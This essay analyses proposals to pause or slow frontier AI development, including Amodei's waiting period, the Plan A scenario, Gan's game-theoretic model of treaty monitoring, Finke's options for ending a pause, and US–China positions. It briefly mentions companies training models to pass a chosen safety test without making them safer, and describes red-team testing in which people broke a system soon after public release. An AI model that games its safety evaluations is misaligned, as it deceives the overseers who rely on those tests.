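The US government might have to waive antitrust law for AI companies to coordinate, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

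In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added a proposed legal requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait that exempts safety research, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

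The total delay depends heavily on the length of each wait. Suppose, as the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) does in a critical reply, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, that superintelligence is six model generations away. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Even that is a maximum, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait. Like MIRI, Häggström compares the situation to driving in fog near a cliff, and says the driver must stop, not just slow down a little.

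Plan A is the most detailed of the five. The AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, published it in July 2026. Plan A is written as a story about the years to 2040, but Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *AI 2040*, call it a recommendation, not a prediction. ITmedia's *「AIがもたらす破滅の回避には米中合意が必要」 レポートが描く人類とAIの生存戦略* summarises the timetable. In 2029 the United States and China agree to temporarily halt new models, while existing ones keep running. Capabilities then rise under joint control until 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts. Governments hold it there while researchers learn to train honest AI reliably and to check that they have succeeded. From 2040, governments loosen the limit if safety is confirmed.

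| Proposal | What stops | What continues | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Less capable AI | Scientific consensus and strong public support, with no named judge |
| Miotti | Development of superintelligence | Less capable AI | No condition given |
| Sanders | Advanced AI development for a time; superintelligence permanently | Presumably the use of existing models | No condition given for the temporary halt |
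| Amodei's speed limit | Using a new frontier model to build the next one | Training, safety research and other uses | After 60 to 90 days, unless an agency extends the wait |
| Plan A | New models for a time from 2029; progress beyond top human experts from 2035 | Use of existing models, safety research and rapid economic growth | From 2040, once safety is confirmed |

### Gan's model of a pause between two rivals

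Plan A holds its limit for about five years. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) whether two rivals would keep such a bargain for that long. Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. The leader has just reached AI that can automate machine learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

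The follower advances through its own research and by picking up knowledge from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy as it gets closer, until it depends on its own slower research. Let G be the gap in capability, δ the share of it that copying closes each month, and a the speed of the follower's own research. If a is constant, the follower catches up after

T = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

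months. Gan's full example, in which research also speeds up, gives 12 months. A six-month lead therefore lasts twice as long as it sounds.

If both countries pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so research speed doubles every year. If the follower starts cheating two years into the pause, it starts from the capability it had when the pause began but does research four times as fast, and catches up in 5.74 months.

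Monitoring has to deter this. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats without an answer gets 3.2, and a country that keeps waiting while its rival cheats gets 0.6. If inspectors find the cheating in time, the other country restarts and both are back in a race worth 1.0. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of being caught in time reaches

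(3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0) ≈ 32 per cent.

Let m be the average number of findings inspectors would make about a cheat per month, and w the number of months a finding stays useful. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). This requires mw to be at least 0.383, which corresponds to a chance of about 32%. If findings stay useful for less time, inspectors must make more of them per month to keep the same chance.

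Monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27m, where m is the number of findings per month. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing, neither country will accept more than 0.056 findings per month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives about 6.9 months, the shortest catch-up time at which the bargain still works.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings per month needed | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
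|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls below 6.9 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8 of the example's 36-month pause. By then, too little time remains for a cheating country to pull ahead before the scheduled restart. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If a country needs two months to restart its programme after catching another country cheating, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9.

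The two countries could also agree to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. This would make cooperation safer and more valuable, so both sides would have less reason to cheat and more reason to pay for monitoring. In the example, this research commitment extends the agreement to month 25.5.

### Which numbers are assumptions

Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost, and says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The 18-month timetable, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project, which wrote Plan A. The model also fixes the time available to catch a cheating leader at 12 months. If that time shrinks as chips accumulate, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

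The dates are even more sensitive to the assumed level of danger. The payoffs are based on a 40 per cent chance that a race causes catastrophe, but Gan's simulation of the same scenario gives 80 per cent. At 80 per cent, a country that catches its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join a race, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research makes the threat credible after about six months, and cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. These figures are far too sensitive to the assumptions to forecast how long a treaty would last.

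The model also assumes that being overtaken temporarily is a serious loss. In the example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level first, at month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, this follower gains nothing decisive by cheating. The time limit still applies, though, if a country could use a temporary lead to disable its rival's computers.

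Plan A also pauses later than the countries in Gan's example, which pause at the start of the 18-month climb. It pauses near the end, when AI makes research about ten times as productive. The model's dates therefore don't apply directly to Plan A, but they aren't needed for its main point, which is that an unchanged lead in capability can hide the fact that the time to respond is shrinking.

### Would a cap on chips stop the clock?

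Gan's proof that the catch-up time keeps falling depends on computing power growing. Gan does not work out the case of no growth, but shows that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the first catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. Setting growth to zero in Gan's equations, with the other parameters unchanged, gives about 15 months, whether the follower cheats in the first month or the fiftieth. Without growth, the required monitoring stays constant and affordable, and the agreement no longer has a built-in expiry date.

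A cap on chips would therefore change the result, at least in theory. MIRI's draft has no such cap, so its inspections would have to speed up as the number of chips grew.

But a cap would not be enough without limits on research like those MIRI proposes. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a secret project with a fixed number of chips would gain almost as much from those improvements as from doubling its chips every six months, which is a fourfold increase a year.

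A cap would also make hidden chips more valuable. A secret cluster of 100,000 chips matters more if governments have closed the factories and dismantled most data centres than if monitored companies own many millions of chips. Fewer chips would limit the use of existing AI, which would sharply reduce the economic growth expected under Plan A, and with it the gain from cooperation that pays for monitoring in Gan's model. A slow, monitored increase in chips may be easier to agree on than a complete stop, though it would only delay the problem.

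### Ending by date, by evidence or by consent

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zurich, examines how governments might end a pause. It assumes a treaty between China and the NATO countries that caps the computation used in training. A few states outside the treaty could still develop AI, though they are well behind. Governments would raise the cap in steps as they met agreed conditions. Finke surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found none with criteria for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

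Finke judged possible conditions by how accurately they track the real danger, how easily others can verify them, how much freedom they leave each state, and how much precedent they have. Fixed dates do best on precedent.

| How the limit is lifted | Accuracy | Verifiability | Freedom left to states |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a fixed date | Low | High | Medium |
| When safety has improved enough | High | Medium | Medium |
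| After a period without AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium |
| When a joint global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| No condition, so all parties must agree | Medium | High | Low |
| One state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | Low | High |

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to check, but AI may be no safer by then. Companies would know when they could restart, so they could buy chips and prepare large training runs in advance, as governments prepared nuclear tests during the 1958–1961 moratorium. They would also lobby hard against renewal. But a date reassures states that fear a permanent ban. It also reduces the temptation to cheat near the end, because too little time is left to overtake anyone. That benefit disappears if everyone expects the pause to be extended.

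Ending the pause based on evidence fits its purpose best, provided that governments can agree on what evidence counts. They could ask a panel of experts whether the risk of extinction is low enough, but a government more worried about unemployment, or less worried about extinction, might reject the answer. Narrower questions are easier to settle, such as whether testers can make a model produce harmful output within a set number of hours. In one such exercise that Finke describes, no tester broke the system on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of testing. When the developers opened it to the public, several people did so within five days.

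People with money at stake would try to influence the evidence. A company could train its models to pass the chosen test without making them safer. If the treaty required a period without AI incidents before the pause could end, somebody who wanted to prolong the pause could cause one on purpose. The two conditions in the October 2025 statement are also vulnerable, because a small number of scientists could deny that there was a consensus, and a government could choose an opinion poll that suited it.

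If ending the pause requires every government's consent, any one of them can block it. A country that is behind might do so even after the danger has passed, because the pause protects its position. The moratorium on commercial whaling has lasted since the 1980s partly because nobody can gather the three-quarters majority needed to lift it. If continuing the pause requires every government's consent, one impatient country can end it while it is still needed. The agreement must settle what happens when governments disagree, and this default may matter more than the conditions for ending the pause.

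Finke recommends combining a five-year cap with conditions that a new organisation would propose during that time, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and damage to society. If governments could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. Restrictions would already be in force while the experts worked, which is sensible because the right conditions are not yet known. But an extension needs agreement, so a government that wants to race could refuse every proposal and wait for the five years to end. Finke suggests that agreement among a subset of the signatories could be enough, which would help only if the leading countries accepted being outvoted.

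A state could also leave at four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it, such as a country outside the treaty catching up. Finke chose four months because the fastest frontier data centre so far took about that long to build. But the treaty should let a party suspend its obligations at once if it proves that another has cheated. If it had to wait four months before restarting, cooperation in Gan's example would hold only until about the fourth month of the pause.

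### The case against a pause

A pause would certainly do harm, while the catastrophe it is meant to prevent may never happen. Amodei believes AI could help cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die every year. If better AI could eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would lead to about six million more deaths.

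The strength of this objection depends on where development stops. Sanders would stop it at roughly its 2026 level. Plan A lets AI reach the level of top human experts before the long pause, and its scenario has the economy growing by about 100 per cent a year by 2035. If such growth is realistic, most of the medical benefits would arrive before the pause or during it.

Critics can also cite Gan's simulation, in which each additional year of pause reduces the risk by less. A race leads to catastrophe in 80 per cent of cases. A mutual pause of one year reduces that to 27 per cent, two years to 7, three years to 2.3 and four years to 1.5. Someone who accepted all of Gan's assumptions might want a two-year pause but not a five-year one. These figures assume that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. Without that assumption, a two-year pause still leaves a 79 per cent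 chance of catastrophe.

Many opponents of a pause worry more that a rival will get ahead. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. The September plan would therefore keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, according to *Anthropic CEO's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. In Gan's example, a leader that pauses alone has only 12 months before the follower passes it.

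Slowing down alone can increase the danger. Gan tests a rule under which researchers may use only models that are some months old, much like Amodei's waiting period. The rule lowers the risk from the leader's own AI from 75 per cent to 68. But if the follower keeps racing, the risk to the world rises from 80 per cent to 87, because the leader slows down most when its AI is already very capable, and the follower catches up. Fixing the share of computing power used for research at 5 per cent and for safety at 25 per cent brings the risk down to 41 per cent. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project proposes something similar for American companies. Auditors would check that each company spends a minimum amount of computing power on safety research and publishes the results.

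A treaty would end the open race, but countries would still fear a secret one. The monitoring in Gan's example deters a government that weighs the odds, but a government that cheats anyway has a 68 per cent chance of success. Reducing that chance to 20 per cent at the start of the pause would take about two and a half times as much monitoring as either country is willing to pay for. A leader who considers defeat intolerable has good reason not to accept that risk. Supporters need either much cheaper inspections or a stronger punishment than resuming the race.

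Plan A relies partly on the threat of punishment. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* describes a deliberate move to "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could presumably destroy the other's data centres. Gan's model doesn't include this threat. The threat could make cheating much less attractive, but a government that wrongly suspected its rival of cheating could also start a conflict by attacking the rival's data centres.

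The remaining objection is that rules written around today's leading developers protect them, much as a fissile material cut-off would protect states with large stocks. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, argued in Freedom Bunker that Amodei's rules would let companies with many lawyers shut out everyone else. Le Pogam also complained that Amodei had not explained who would control the officials with power to stop development. An agency that can extend a waiting period without limit does need oversight by a court or legislature.

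Plan A is meant to avoid this by making AI research public and letting dozens of companies around the world catch up. But in Gan's model, an agreement is harder to keep when rivals are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and at the baseline monitoring cost the agreement never starts. Spreading the technology may well be fairer, but it makes fast and cheap verification more important.

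### What Washington and Beijing had said by December 2026

The US government has chosen voluntary controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what the White House calls "super intelligence" (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies promise technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and letting companies police themselves.

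According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, an executive order issued the same day directs federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" where the law allows, and calls for a federal definition within 60 days. This would complicate a treaty banning superintelligence, which would need its own definition if American law used the term for today's chatbots.

The US government has also shown that it can quickly stop the use of a finished model. Earlier in 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, and the company had to disable both, as Miotti recounts in Persuasion. The controls restricted access to the models but did not limit training.

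In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The think tank IFP recommends using the new US–Chinese dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, reports that the US treasury secretary said humans must always be involved in military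 decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included an agreement on this. Neither government's account mentioned a pause, a limit on training or a cap on chips.
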